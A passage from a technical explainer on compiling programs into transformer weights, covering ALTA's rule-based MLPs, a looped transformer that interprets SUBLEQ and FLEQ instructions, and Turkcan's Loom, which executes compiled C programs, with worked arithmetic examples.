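A condition can only test a value that has its own dimension. Numerical and set variables are not encoded this way, since a number occupies a single dimension and a set puts a 1 in several. ALTA's MLP therefore has four layers of weights. The first two convert numbers and sets to one-hot form, and the last two apply the rules. A program that uses only categorical variables, like the parity program above, does not need the first two.

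A network can use step functions to round a number to the nearest value on the programmer's list. If $c$ is a large constant, $\sigma(c(v - t))$ is 0 when the number $v$ is below the threshold $t$ and 1 once $v is slightly above it. Subtracting one step from another gives 1 between two thresholds and 0 elsewhere, which is the one-hot entry for the value between them. Shaw and colleagues took loose inspiration for their MLPs from Michael Nielsen's online explanation of how neural networks can compute any function by combining such steps.

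The one-layer parity program depends on this conversion. Its head returns $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the number of ones in the input. For inputs with up to 20 ones, the MLP has to distinguish 21 values from 1 down to 1/21, and the closest two, 1/20 and 1/21, differ by only 0.0024. This version of the program has 31 rules, which is consistent with ten rules that set the parity to 1 when the count is odd and 21 that erase the head's output.

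For a set variable, the programmer lists the sets that can occur, and each set counts as one value. A hidden unit can recognise a set with a weight of 1 on every member, a weight of −1 on every non-member and a bias of 1 minus the number of members. A missing or extra member reduces the sum from 1 to 0. The size of the MLP depends on how many sets the programmer lists. An ALTA version of `frac_prevs` for 20 positions would need only the 20 sets $\{0\}$, $\{0, 1\}$ and so on, out of more than a million possible sets of positions.

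### How many rules real programs need

Large programs have too many combinations of values to derive the rules by running a Python function on each one. The variables of the SCAN program have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations. Checking a billion of them per second would take about $10^{51}$ seconds.

For such programs, the programmer writes loops that generate the rules directly. For parity, the loops look like this in outline:

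```
for done = 0 and done_left = 1:
    add a rule that sets done to 1
    for each value of parity_left and parity:
        add a rule that sets parity to (parity_left XOR parity)
```

ALTA tracks which variables the surrounding loops have fixed and uses their values as the rule's conditions. The rule for `done` is outside the inner loop, so it has two conditions and covers every value of the other variables. Inside the inner loop, the same line would produce four rules with four conditions each. The size of the compiled network therefore depends on both the task and how carefully someone writes the program. Shaw and colleagues base all their reported hidden-unit counts on rules written this way.

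On that basis, the SCAN program compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The comparison with $10^{60}$ overstates the practical saving over Tracr because it assumes a single table over all the variables. A Tracr programmer would presumably split the function into steps that involve two or three variables each, which would require much smaller tables but more layers. ALTA doesn't need this split because each rule can include only the variables relevant to it, even when there are many others.

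The addition program uses only 884 rules, although its variables, as printed, can take more than 700 million combinations of values at a single position. Most differences between these combinations do not affect the outcome. For example, whether a pointer moves left does not depend on the digits it points to.

Rules work much less well for the SUBLEQ interpreter, which needs on the order of $N^3$ of them, where $N$ is the number of values a memory cell can hold. To store the result of a subtraction, a rule has to specify the address of the cell, the number in it and the number to subtract, and there are about $N$ possibilities for each. With 100 possible values, the interpreter needs about a million rules. The compiler treats 57 and 58 as unrelated categories, so it can't express subtraction as a single operation that works for all numbers. In an earlier SUBLEQ transformer by Giannou and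 colleagues, the number of hidden units grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

### The 2025 compiler

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) changed the compiler to reduce the number of weights. They needed a transformer that can simulate any Turing machine program for a proof about how short a description of a trained model can be. The proof requires that the number of weights not grow with the running time, and that only the part holding the program and the machine's memory grow with the space available.

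One change is a new variable type for bits, which stores a bit as a 0 or a 1 in a single dimension. The original compiler uses two dimensions, one for each value. A rule that requires the bit to be 1 still has a weight of 1, while a rule that requires it to be 0 has a weight of −1. The bias must then count only the conditions that require a 1, so that the sum reaches 1 when the rule applies. For example, the parity rule that changes `parity` from 0 to 1 would have weights of 1 for `done_left` and `parity_left`, weights of −1 for `done` and `parity`, and a bias of −1. These four bits use four dimensions instead of eight. The rules that erase a 0 would also become unnecessary, because an erased bit and a 0 are now stored the same way.

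The new compiler also lets a rule add a fixed number to a numerical variable. The compiler writes that number into the rule's row of $W_2$, in the variable's dimension, and the residual connection adds it to the variable's current value. If a counter is a categorical variable, the program needs a separate rule for each step, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, so counting to 1,000 takes 1,000 rules. With a numerical variable, one rule for +1 and another for −1 are enough, whatever the starting value. The programmer no longer has to list the values that the variable can take, so the MLP doesn't grow with them, but rules cannot use a numerical variable as a condition.

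These counters can produce fractions when combined with an attention head. To output 3/4, the transformer counts up to 3 in a variable at the start position and keeps that variable at 0 everywhere else. It also marks four positions, including the start. A head that averages the variable over the marked positions then returns 3/4. The new compiler allows several output variables, so the transformer can produce one number for each possible answer. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, which the original ALTA could not conveniently express.

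The imitated program is stored outside the MLP, in the embeddings of extra tokens at the start of the input (an embedding is the vector with which a token enters the residual stream), with one weight per bit. Shaw and colleagues also analyzed storing the program in the MLP, as rules that write one symbol after another into the machine's memory. A program of $L$ symbols then requires about $L$ rules and an index with about $L$ values, which widens the residual stream. Each rule has a weight for every dimension, even if most of these weights are zero, so the matrices have on the order of $L^2$ entries. For 1,000 symbols, that is about a million entries, compared with a thousand weights in the embeddings. Replacing each large matrix with the product of two narrow ones, a common compression method, would not help much because the rank of these matrices also grows in proportion to $L$.

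For an experiment on parity, the same researchers adapted the compiler differently, so that they could start training from compiled weights. Their transformer applied 42 layers, and they could not train one that deep without some form of normalisation. Layer normalisation would have changed the stored values, so they used tanh, which squeezes each number separately to between −1 and 1. The compiler then represents a value with a single 1 and with −1 in place of the zeros, and multiplies the weights by a constant so that the results land where tanh is nearly flat and small errors almost vanish. Zeros would work poorly because tanh is steepest at 0, and the larger weights would magnify any error there.

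## Programs as data: a looped transformer that runs instructions

Tracr and ALTA compile each program into the weights, but in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) worked out the weights of an interpreter, which reads its program from the input and executes one instruction per pass. Long before this, von Neumann's report on the EDVAC, an early electronic computer, described a stored-program machine built from simplified neurons, according to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026).

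The instruction language is SUBLEQ, whose only instruction has three addresses, a, b and c:

```
mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
otherwise:      go to the next instruction
```

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, writes in *Can You Train a Computer?* that he cared only about being able to understand the one instruction. But programs become long because they have to build every other operation from subtraction. To add cell x to cell y, a program needs a spare cell z that holds 0. It subtracts x from z, which leaves −x there, and then subtracts z from y. To jump unconditionally, it subtracts a spare cell from itself, since the result is always 0.

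### The layout of the input

The input has $n$ positions in three groups. The scratchpad holds whatever the current instruction needs, much like the registers of a processor. Each memory position holds one integer of $N$ bits, and each instruction position holds the three addresses of one instruction. The dimensions of the residual stream divide up as follows, with logarithms to base 2:

| Number of dimensions | Scratchpad | Memory position | Instruction position |
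|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \log n$ | empty | empty | addresses a, b, c |
| $N$ | empty | stored integer | empty |
| $2N$ | the two numbers to subtract | empty | empty |
| $3 \log n$ | copy of the current instruction | empty | empty |
| $\log n$ | program counter | empty | empty |
| $\log n$ | empty | its own address | its own address |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scratchpad can extend over several positions, but the SUBLEQ machine keeps all its working data in the first. Empty dimensions contain 0. Everywhere else, +1 stands for bit 1 and −1 for bit 0. Negative integers are in two's complement, the usual computer format, in which the top bit has a negative place value. With four bits, 1111 means −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1.

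### Binary addresses

A one-hot index like ALTA's needs a dimension for every position, while a binary address for 1,024 positions needs only ten. With eight positions, the address of position 5 is 101, or $(1, -1, 1)$ as a vector. When attention takes the dot product of two addresses, each bit on which they agree adds 1 and each bit on which they differ subtracts 1:

$$p_i \cdot p_j = \log n - 2h_{ij},$$

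where $h_{ij}$ is the number of differing bits. The score reaches its maximum only if no bit differs, so every address matches itself best. Wrong addresses no longer all score 0, as they do with one-hot encodings. For the address 5, position 5 scores 3, positions 1, 4 and 7 score 1, positions 3 and 6 score −1, and position 2 scores −3. But even the closest wrong address falls short by 2.

### Reading and writing through an average

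The scratchpad reads by copying the contents of the position whose address it holds. The query and key matrices are identical, and both add a position's pointer to its own address. The scratchpad has a pointer but no address of its own, and the other positions have an address but no pointer, so the sum is always a single address.

If the scratchpad points to position $i$, its query matches two keys equally well: that of position $i$ and its own. Softmax gives each of them half the weight. Let $v_s$ be the old contents of the scratchpad dimensions that the program wants to overwrite, and $v_i$ the contents of position $i$. The head writes their average to a set of temporary dimensions:

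$$u = \frac{v_s + v_i}{2}.$$

The MLP can recover $v_i$ because the scratchpad still contains $v_s$. It adds $2(u - v_s)$ to the old contents:

$$v_s + 2(u - v_s) = 2u - v_s = v_i.$$

If the scratchpad holds 4 and position $i$ holds 10, the average is 7, and $2 \times 7 - 4 = 10$.

Only the scratchpad should make this change, although the same MLP runs at every position. The last dimension in the layout, here called $\beta$, makes the distinction. With a large constant $C$, the MLP adds

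$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(u - v) - C(1-\beta)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-2(u - v) - C(1-\beta)\big)$$

to the contents $v$. In the scratchpad, $\beta$ is 1 and the terms with $C$ vanish. One ReLU then passes positive changes and the other negative ones, so the difference is $2(u-v)$. At all other positions, $-C$ pushes both inputs below zero and nothing changes. Two more ReLUs per dimension clear the temporary storage.

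Writing uses the same attention pattern, but the MLP now makes the change outside the scratchpad. Position $i$ has received the same average, so it computes $2u - v_i = v_s$. With the numbers above, that is $2 \times 7 - 10 = 4$, the value in the scratchpad. Every other memory position matches only itself. Its "average" is its own contents, and the change is zero. (The printed formula for writing adds the second ReLU, but it has to subtract it, as the formula for reading does.)

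Because the query and key matrices are identical, each memory position attends to itself and keeps its contents. Separate matrices, with only the pointer in the query, would avoid the even split, but memory positions would then have a query of zeros, and each would receive an average over the whole sequence.

### Choosing the next instruction

The program counter is a binary address, so moving to the next instruction means adding 1 in binary. Giannou and colleagues do this with a single hidden layer that can add any two binary numbers. Bit $i$ of a sum depends only on the lowest $i$ bits of the two numbers. If the numbers formed by those bits add up to $s$, bit $i$ of the sum is 1 when $s$ lies between $2^{i-1}$ and $2^i - 1$, or is at least $3 \cdot 2^{i-1}$. For the third bit, that means from 4 to 7, or 12 and above. The bit changes value at three points as $s$ increases, and each change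 takes two ReLUs. Two more ReLUs remove the old value, which the residual connection would otherwise keep, so the adder has eight hidden units per bit.

The jump depends on a flag that is 1 when the result of the subtraction is zero or negative. For a result with bits $b_1$ to $b_N$, where $b_N$ is the top bit,

$$\mathrm{flag} = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_N) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\Big).$$

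The first term is 1 for negative numbers. The second is 1 only if all $N$ bits are −1, which is how the machine stores zero. (The printed version has $1 + N$ in place of $1 - N$, which would give zero a flag of $2N + 1$.) The MLP then chooses between the incremented counter and the address c, bit by bit:

$$p_{\mathrm{next}} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{\mathrm{PC}+1} - \mathrm{flag}) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_c - (1 - \mathrm{flag})\big) - 1.$$

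If the flag is 0, the second ReLU receives at most 0, so it outputs 0 and the rest of the formula gives $p_{\mathrm{PC}+1}$. If the flag is 1, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the result is $p_c$.

### One instruction from start to finish

The following program subtracts 3 from 5 repeatedly until the result is no longer positive. It uses eight positions and four-bit integers.

| Position | Contents |
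|---|---|
| 0 | scratchpad |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | SUBLEQ(3, 4, 7) |
| 6 | SUBLEQ(1, 1, 5) |
| 7 | SUBLEQ(1, 2, 7) |

The first pass executes the instruction at position 5, leaves 2 in cell 4 and moves on to position 6. The second pass subtracts cell 1 from itself and jumps back to position 5. In the third pass, the program counter is 101 again and cell 4 holds 2:

| Stage | What happens | Result |
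|---|---|---|
| Read the instruction | The scratchpad copies position 5 | a = 011, b = 100, c = 111 |
| Read the data | Two heads copy cells 3 and 4 | 0011 (3) and 0010 (2) |
| Negate | The MLP flips 0011 to 1100 and adds 1 | 1101 (−3) |
| Add | The MLP adds 0010 and 1101 | 1111 (−1) |
| Write | Position 4 takes over the result | cell 4 holds −1 |
| Set the flag | The top bit is 1 | flag = 1 |
| Choose the next address | The options are 110 and 111 | program counter = 111 |
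| Correct errors | The MLP rounds every entry | exact −1, 0 or 1 |

The program counter now points to position 7, which ends the program. The instruction there subtracts 0 from −1, gets −1 and jumps to itself, so further passes change nothing. Giannou and colleagues reserve the first two memory cells for these constants. Unlike a compiled ALTA program with a halting variable, their transformer cannot stop by itself, so someone has to set the number of passes.

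### Nine layers, two heads

A looped transformer with nine layers, two heads and width $O(\log n + N)$ can run SUBLEQ programs (Lemma 4 of the paper). Here $n$ is the length of the input, which grows in proportion to the program and its memory, and $N$ is the number of bits per integer. The integers range from $-2^{N-1} + 1$ to $2^{N-1} - 1$.

Each instruction passes once through nine distinct layers. Giannou and colleagues never add up the count. Their steps use one layer to read the instruction, one to read the data, three to subtract, one to write, one to set the flag, two to choose the next address and one to correct errors. That makes ten, but they note that the subtraction can use the MLP of the layer before it, which would reduce the total to nine.

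The machine needs two heads because it reads cells a and b at the same time. The rows of that table add up to a width of $8 \log n + 3N + 1$ dimensions, not counting temporary storage. For 1,024 positions and 16-bit integers, this is 129. Doubling the number of positions adds eight dimensions, and each extra bit of integer size adds three.

Attention keeps the width so small. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes a 23-layer MLP without attention that can also execute SUBLEQ, using one-bit memory cells. But it must hold the whole program and all the data in one vector, so its width grows in proportion to the memory size rather than to the logarithm of that size.

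The transformer still processes all $n$ positions for each instruction, although only one memory cell and the program counter change. Full attention compares every position with every other, but Giannou and colleagues point out that only the scratchpad needs to attend to the whole sequence. Restricting attention accordingly reduces the computation it requires from $O(n^2 d)$ to $O(nd)$, where $d$ is the width.

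### Keeping softmax errors small

Like ALTA's heads, the read and write heads need a large constant $\lambda$, which here multiplies the scores directly. Giannou and colleagues call it the temperature, although raising it sharpens softmax and a higher temperature usually flattens it. When the scratchpad in the example reads position 5, the scratchpad and position 5 both score 3, and no other position scores more than 1. At $\lambda = 1$, each gets a weight of only 0.41. At $\lambda = 10$, the other six positions together get about three billionths of the weight.

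For a general bound, suppose no entry of the input is larger than $G$. The error of a read or write then stays below $\epsilon$ if

$$\lambda > \ln \frac{G\,d\,n^3}{\epsilon}.$$

With $G = 1$, 129 dimensions, 1,024 positions and an error of 0.01, $\lambda$ has to be about 30. Doubling the number of positions adds about 2 to $\lambda$. The proof assumes that wrong addresses fall short by 1, but they fall short by at least 2, so roughly half this value would be enough.

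The last layer removes the remaining error. Every entry should be −1, 0 or 1, and as long as the error is less than one half, a staircase of four ReLUs can return the exact value. Small errors therefore do not build up from one instruction to the next. They can still grow within an instruction, because the subtraction comes before the correction. In a 16-bit number, the adder gives the top bit 32,768 times the weight of the lowest, so it magnifies an error in reading the top bit by about as much. By the bound above, $\lambda$ would have to rise by about 10 to compensate.

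### FLEQ: instructions that call functions

Multiplying two matrices with nothing but subtraction would take a very long program. The paper therefore generalises SUBLEQ to an instruction called FLEQ:

```
mem[c] = f_m(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] <= 0: go to instruction p
```

The functions $f_1$ to $f_M$ are built into the weights, and each instruction selects one by its number $m$. The operands can be numbers, vectors or matrices. A matrix with $d$ columns occupies $d$ neighbouring positions, and its address is that of the first column. SUBLEQ is the special case in which the function is subtraction and the result replaces the second operand and also serves as the flag.

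Each function is a small transformer with its own heads and its own dimensions in the scratchpad. After reading the operands, the MLP copies them into the dimensions of the function whose number matches $m$, using the same dot-product test as for addresses. All the functions run side by side in every pass, and the MLP copies back the output of the selected one. If function $i$ has $l_i$ layers and $h_i$ heads, and $d$ now stands for the largest matrix size, the whole machine has

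$$9 + \max_i l_i \ \text{layers}, \qquad \sum_i h_i \ \text{heads}, \qquad \text{width } O(Md + \log n).$$

An extra function always makes the network wider, but makes it deeper only if it has more layers than all the others.

The transformer multiplies matrices using attention, which already computes dot products between all pairs of positions. These are the entries of a matrix product, but softmax exponentiates them and divides by the sum of the exponentials. To recover the original values, the weights first scale every dot product $x$ by a small constant $\delta$, because $e^{\delta x}$ is close to $1 + \delta x$ when $\delta x$ is small. Extra positions with a large fixed score dominate the sum, so the denominator is nearly constant. The MLP can then subtract 1 and divide by $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.001$, a product of 6 comes out as 6.018. A smaller $\delta$ improves the approximation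 but increases rounding error. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ the products could only take values about 0.12 apart.

Giannou and colleagues approximate functions such as the square root by adding up sigmoids, S-shaped curves of the form $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Softmax gives a position exactly this weight when the position scores $u + \ln k$ and $k$ others score 0. Barron proved in 1993 that a sum of $m$ sigmoids can approximate a large class of functions with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Each sigmoid uses one attention head, although another version uses a single head and more dimensions.

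The paper reports the following sizes:

| Construction | Distinct layers | Heads | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBLEQ | 9 | 2 | depends on the task |
| Calculator with six functions | 12 | $m$ | one instruction per operation |
| Matrix inversion | 13 | 1 | 8 instructions |
| Power iteration | 13 | 1 | 13 instructions |
| Gradient descent on a two-layer network | 13 | 1 | grows with the number of data points |

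The lengths leave out the instruction that ends the program. The number 13 comes from the matrix transpose function, which has four layers, more than any other function used here. Programs need the transpose because the multiplication function returns $A^\top B$ instead of $AB$. The single head in the last three rows is hard to reconcile with the general formula, because matrix inversion uses separate functions for multiplication, subtraction and transposition, which should take at least three heads.

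Matrix inversion uses Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate $X$ of the inverse of $A$ with the better estimate $X(2I - AX)$. For a 1 × 1 matrix containing 4, an initial estimate of 0.2 becomes 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.24999936. Each update takes six instructions, so it needs six passes and 78 applied layers. Power iteration finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The program then scales the vector to length 1. It uses a version of Newton's method for this too, because the built-in approximations of the square root and the inverse would add error.

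The gradient descent programs train a model whose parameters are stored as data in the transformer's memory, so the transformer's own weights never change. In the version for linear models, the program takes one data point $(x, y)$ at a time, computes the error $w \cdot x - y$, multiplies it by $x$ and a step size, and subtracts the result from $w$. With $w = 1$, $x = 2$, $y = 5$ and a step size of 0.1, the error is −3 and $w$ becomes 1.6.

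To move on to the next data point, the program increments the addresses inside its own first three instructions. It can do this because FLEQ stores instructions and data in the same dimensions, whereas the SUBLEQ machine stores them separately. Otherwise, the program would need seven instructions for each data point, or 7,000 for a thousand points, instead of 16 in total. The version for two-layer networks repeats its code for each data point to keep the printed listing simple.

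FLEQ lacks the exact error correction of the SUBLEQ machine because real numbers have no fixed list of values to round to, so errors add up. To keep the total error within $\epsilon$ after $T$ instructions, each instruction may contribute only $\epsilon/T$. This adds $\ln T$ to the bound on $\lambda$, or about 14 for a million instructions.

### How general is the computer?

Giannou and colleagues call their machine a general-purpose computer, and it does run arbitrary programs on fixed weights, within the limits of its memory. Ten-bit addresses reach 1,024 positions, which the program and its data must share. A larger program needs a transformer with longer addresses and therefore new weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that a looped transformer is universal in the theoretical sense only with a large enough context. But physical processors also have fixed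 address lengths, so this limit alone does not disqualify the machine as a general-purpose computer.

The bounded integers are a more serious restriction. Each SUBLEQ instruction refers to fixed cells, and in this version a program cannot change its instructions. A program with 100 instructions can therefore use at most 200 cells, however much memory the transformer has. To prove that the restricted language is still Turing complete, the paper translates programs for a Minsky machine, which stores all its data in a few registers. That proof requires registers that can hold arbitrarily large integers, so it does not apply to $N$-bit cells. The adder also limits the size of integers in practice. For $N$-bit integers it has to handle sums of almost $2^{N+1}$ exactly, but single-precision numbers represent every integer only up to $2^{24}$. Integers of more than 23 bits would need higher precision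 or a different adder.

The paper also contains no running model. Giannou and colleagues leave the implementation and any measurement of the errors to future work. A test run would have exposed the sign mistakes in the formulas for writing and for the flag, though these are easy to repair and do not affect the result. Working models came later, including Turkcan's Loom, which executes compiled C programs. Giannou and colleagues also suggest that language models such as GPT-3 might contain similar subroutines, but they offer no evidence and warn that the way they designed the weights has nothing in common with how real models are trained.

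### The SUBLEQ interpreter in ALTA

The interpreter Shaw and colleagues wrote in ALTA lets programs change their own instructions, as the original SUBLEQ does. In the original language, program and data share one memory and an instruction is three neighbouring cells, so a program can subtract from an address as it would from any other number. This matters even for simple tasks such as going through a list. *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (2011) gives a five-instruction program that prints "Hello world" by increasing the address in its first instruction each time round the loop. If the instructions could not change, the program would need separate code for every letter.

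In the ALTA version, every position in the sequence is one memory cell, and an instruction takes three passes:

1. Attention heads fetch the addresses a, b and c from the current instruction. If a or b is negative, the program halts.
2. Two more heads fetch the contents of cells a and b. Every position computes the difference, and the position whose index is b stores it.
3. Every position updates its record of where the current instruction is, either to c or to three cells further on. If the program should jump and c is negative, it halts.

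No head has to carry the result back to memory, because cell b works it out for itself. The two designs compare as follows:

| | Giannou and colleagues | Shaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct layers | 9 | 1 |
| Applied layers per instruction | 9 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 2 | 5 |
| Encoding of numbers and addresses | binary | one-hot |
| Programs can change their instructions | no | yes |
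| Effect of one more bit per cell on the MLP | a few more hidden units | about eight times as many |
| End of a program | an instruction that jumps to itself | the model halts |
| Tests | none | unit tests with simple programs |

The one-hot encoding makes the ALTA interpreter much larger than the binary machine. Its printed program has ten variables with one dimension for each value a cell can hold, so 100 values take about 1,000 dimensions. The binary machine's layout takes 78 dimensions for seven-bit integers and up to 128 positions. The MLPs differ even more in size. With 16-bit cells, the ALTA interpreter would need on the order of $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ transition rules, so it is practical only for small numbers. This also limits it to a small memory, because the cells have to hold addresses.

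## From one instruction to compiled C programs

A machine whose only instruction is SUBLEQ is tedious to program, since even an addition takes two subtractions and a spare memory cell. Turkcan's Loom still executes one instruction per pass, but it has 22 instructions, and a compiler translates C programs into them. Loom has eight distinct layers. Giannou and colleagues reported nine for a machine that runs only SUBLEQ, although Turkcan counts 13 in their paper and ten in their released code.

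### Eight layers per instruction

The default model has 1,024 positions. Positions 0 to 31 form the scratchpad, positions 32 to 95 are memory cells that each hold one 8-bit integer, and the remaining 928 hold instructions. As in the SUBLEQ machine, +1 stands for bit 1 and −1 for bit 0, and each instruction consists of three addresses, a, b and c.

Loom uses the numbers 0 to 20 in the instruction's existing first field as codes for 21 new operations, which work on cells b and c. These codes don't clash with SUBLEQ addresses, because a program keeps no data in the scratchpad and so a SUBLEQ instruction never has an address below 32 in that field.

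| Layer | Task | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the instruction at the program counter into the scratchpad | 1 |
| 2 | Read cells a, b and c, recognise the operation and prepare two operands | 3 |
| 3 | Follow a pointer or search the memory, then round the operands to ±1 | 2 |
| 4 | Subtract the second operand from the first | 0 |
| 5 | Write the result to memory | 2 |
| 6 | Decide whether to jump, and add 1 to the program counter | 0 |
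| 7 | Choose the next address | 0 |
| 8 | Round the memory and the program counter to ±1 | 0 |

Layer 6 can do two jobs at once because neither needs the other's result. The program ends when the program counter reaches 0, and the software that repeats the passes then stops.

The printed design appears to miss some SUBLEQ instructions. The MLP in layer 2 recognises them by testing only whether the bit worth 32 is set in address a. That bit is set for addresses 32 to 63 but not for 64 to 95, the second half of the memory. C programs should not be affected, because the compiler always puts an operation code in the first field.

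### Every operation becomes a subtraction

Layer 4 performs the same subtraction whatever the instruction. The layers before it choose the operands so that the difference is the result the instruction calls for. If A, B and C are the numbers in cells a, b and c, the main operations work like this:

| Operation | First operand | Second operand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBLEQ | B | A | B − A |
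| SUB | B | C | B − C |
| ADD | B | −C | B + C |
| INC | B | −1 | B + 1 |
| DEC | B | 1 | B − 1 |
| MOV | C | 0 | C |
| AND, OR, XOR | B and C combined bit by bit | 0 | the combination |
| SHL, SHR | B shifted by one bit | 0 | the shifted number |
| LOAD | the cell that C points to | 0 | its contents |
| JMP, JZ, JNZ, CMP | B | 0 | B, written back unchanged |

The four operations in the last row differ only in layer 6, where JMP always jumps, JZ jumps if B is zero, JNZ if B is nonzero, and CMP if B is negative.

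The extra operation INC needs only one hidden unit. The attention heads in layer 2 already deliver B as the first operand, so the MLP just has to supply −1 as the second. The unit's incoming weights are the ten bits of INC's code, written as ±1, and its bias is −9.5. If the first field of the instruction contains that code, the products of the weights and inputs add up to 10 and the unit outputs 0.5. With any other code, they add up to at most 8 and the unit outputs 0. When the unit is active, its outgoing weights write all eight bits of −1 into the second operand.

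AND uses nine hidden units to correct each bit of B that is 1 where C has a 0 and to set the second operand to zero. ADD uses 32 to negate C. Altogether, the operations use about 340 of the 640 hidden units in layer 2.

Multiplication takes several passes. The operation MULACC doubles B and, if B's top bit was 1, adds C. To multiply 3 by 5, a program puts 3 in cell b and 5 in cell c, then repeats MULACC eight times. The first six steps move the two ones of 00000011 to the top, which gives 11000000. The seventh step doubles this, drops the bit that no longer fits and adds 5, which gives 10000101. The eighth does the same and gives 00001111, which is 15. Including the extra work for negative numbers, a multiplication in C compiles to 22 instructions and runs in 24 passes.

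### Subtraction in a single layer

Giannou and colleagues subtract in three stages, but Loom needs only one MLP, with six ReLU units for each bit of the result.

We subtract by hand from right to left because a column may have to borrow from the next. The MLP avoids this sequence by computing each bit of the result directly from all the input bits at or below its position. Bit $i$, counted from the right, has place value $P = 2^{i-1}$. If we drop all the bits above bit $i$ from both numbers, each remaining number lies between $0$ and $2P-1$, so their difference $D$ lies between $-(2P-1)$ and $2P-1$.

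The bits that were cut off can only change the full difference by multiples of $2P$, which do not affect bit $i$. So if $D$ is negative, $2P$ can be added to it, and bit $i$ is 1 exactly when the resulting number is at least $P$. That leaves four ranges, and three simple conditions are enough to tell the ones from the zeros:

| Range of $D$ | $D \ge -P$ | $D \le -1$ | $D \ge P$ | Conditions met | Bit $i$ |
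|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-(2P-1)$ to $-P-1$ | no | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| $-P$ to $-1$ | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| $0$ to $P-1$ | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| $P$ to $2P-1$ | yes | no | yes | 2 | 1 |

Two ReLUs can test one condition. For any integer $t$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is 1 if $t \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Three such pairs count the conditions that hold:

$$k = \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(D+P+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D+P)\big] + \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(-D) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-D-1)\big] + \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(D-P+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D-P)\big].$$

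The count $k$ is always 1 or 2, so $2k - 3$ is −1 or +1, which is how Loom stores the bit.

For 3 − 1 with three-bit numbers, the operands are 011 and 001:

| Bit | $P$ | What is left of the two numbers | $D$ | $k$ | $2k-3$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 011 and 001 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 and 01 | 2 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The partial differences are 2, 2 and 0, and the output is 010, or 2. For 1 − 3, they are −2, −2 and 0. The first two fall in the range from $-P$ to −1, so the output is 110, which is −2 in two's complement. The same six units handle borrowing and negative results without a special case.

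Turkcan proves the formula correct for numbers of any length and also checks it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Layer 6 uses the same pattern to add 1 to the program counter.

### Rounding back to plus or minus 1

The subtraction only works on nearly exact inputs. In an 8-bit operand, the top bit enters $D$ with a weight of 64. If that bit were stored as 0.99 instead of 1, $D$ would be off by 0.64, and the ReLU pairs would no longer return whole numbers. The MLP in layer 3 therefore rounds each bit of both operands to ±1 before the subtraction.

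Like the last layer of the SUBLEQ machine, layer 8 rounds the memory and the program counter for the next pass. It uses six ReLUs per entry to move any value within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to exactly −1 or 1. Larger errors may remain. Errors from the attention heads should be far smaller than 0.1, because at Loom's setting of $\lambda = 10$ a wrong address gets at most about two billionths of the right one's weight.

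### Writing to an address that the program has calculated

C programs often write to an array element whose index they have calculated, as in `board[i] = 5`. Loom's instructions and the addresses in them are fixed, so an ordinary write can't reach a cell whose address depends on `i`. Giannou and colleagues' SUBLEQ machine has the same limitation. Without a special instruction, the compiler has to write a separate case for each possible value of `i`. For the 81 squares of a Sudoku, a single write then takes about 400 instructions.

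The instruction STORE solves this problem without another layer or head. The write head in layer 5 always sends the result to the address stored in the scratchpad as b. When the instruction is STORE, the MLP in layer 2 first replaces this address with the number in cell c plus 32, because the memory begins at position 32. If cell c contains 7, the new address is 39. The operands are B and 0, so the subtraction leaves B unchanged, and layer 5 writes it to position 39.

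A write to a variable index now takes four instructions, and the Sudoku solver shrank from 1,085 instructions to 284. The 801 instructions saved are about as many as two such writes used to take. A program without such writes would not benefit. The shorter solver also fits into a smaller transformer, with 512 positions instead of 2,048 and a width of 146 instead of 164, and the model file shrank from 29 MB to 7.4 MB.

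### Size and tests

The default model has a width of 155 and 4.7 million parameters. About 99.9% of the weights are zero, and the others take only 27 different values. In a trained transformer, most weights would be nonzero and different from one another. Loom's MLP biases can also differ between positions, unlike those in a standard transformer. The parameter count therefore grows with the number of positions, even though the circuits stay the same. The biases added after the ReLUs alone number 8 × 155 × 1,024, or about 1.3 million.

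Turkcan ran 111 tests, and the model passed all of them:

- 42 tests cover the individual instructions, including overflow and jumps that the program should not take.
- 19 tests cover instructions that write to two cells at once, mainly SWAP, which exchanges the contents of cells b and c.
- 50 tests run compiled C programs, such as Fibonacci numbers and greatest common divisors, for up to 1,000 passes.

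On every test program, the transformer gave the same results as an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions, which is good evidence that the weights implement the design correctly. This comparison can't reveal mistakes in the compiler, because both the transformer and the interpreter run the compiler's output. Only the subtraction circuit has been checked on every possible input.

### How fast it runs

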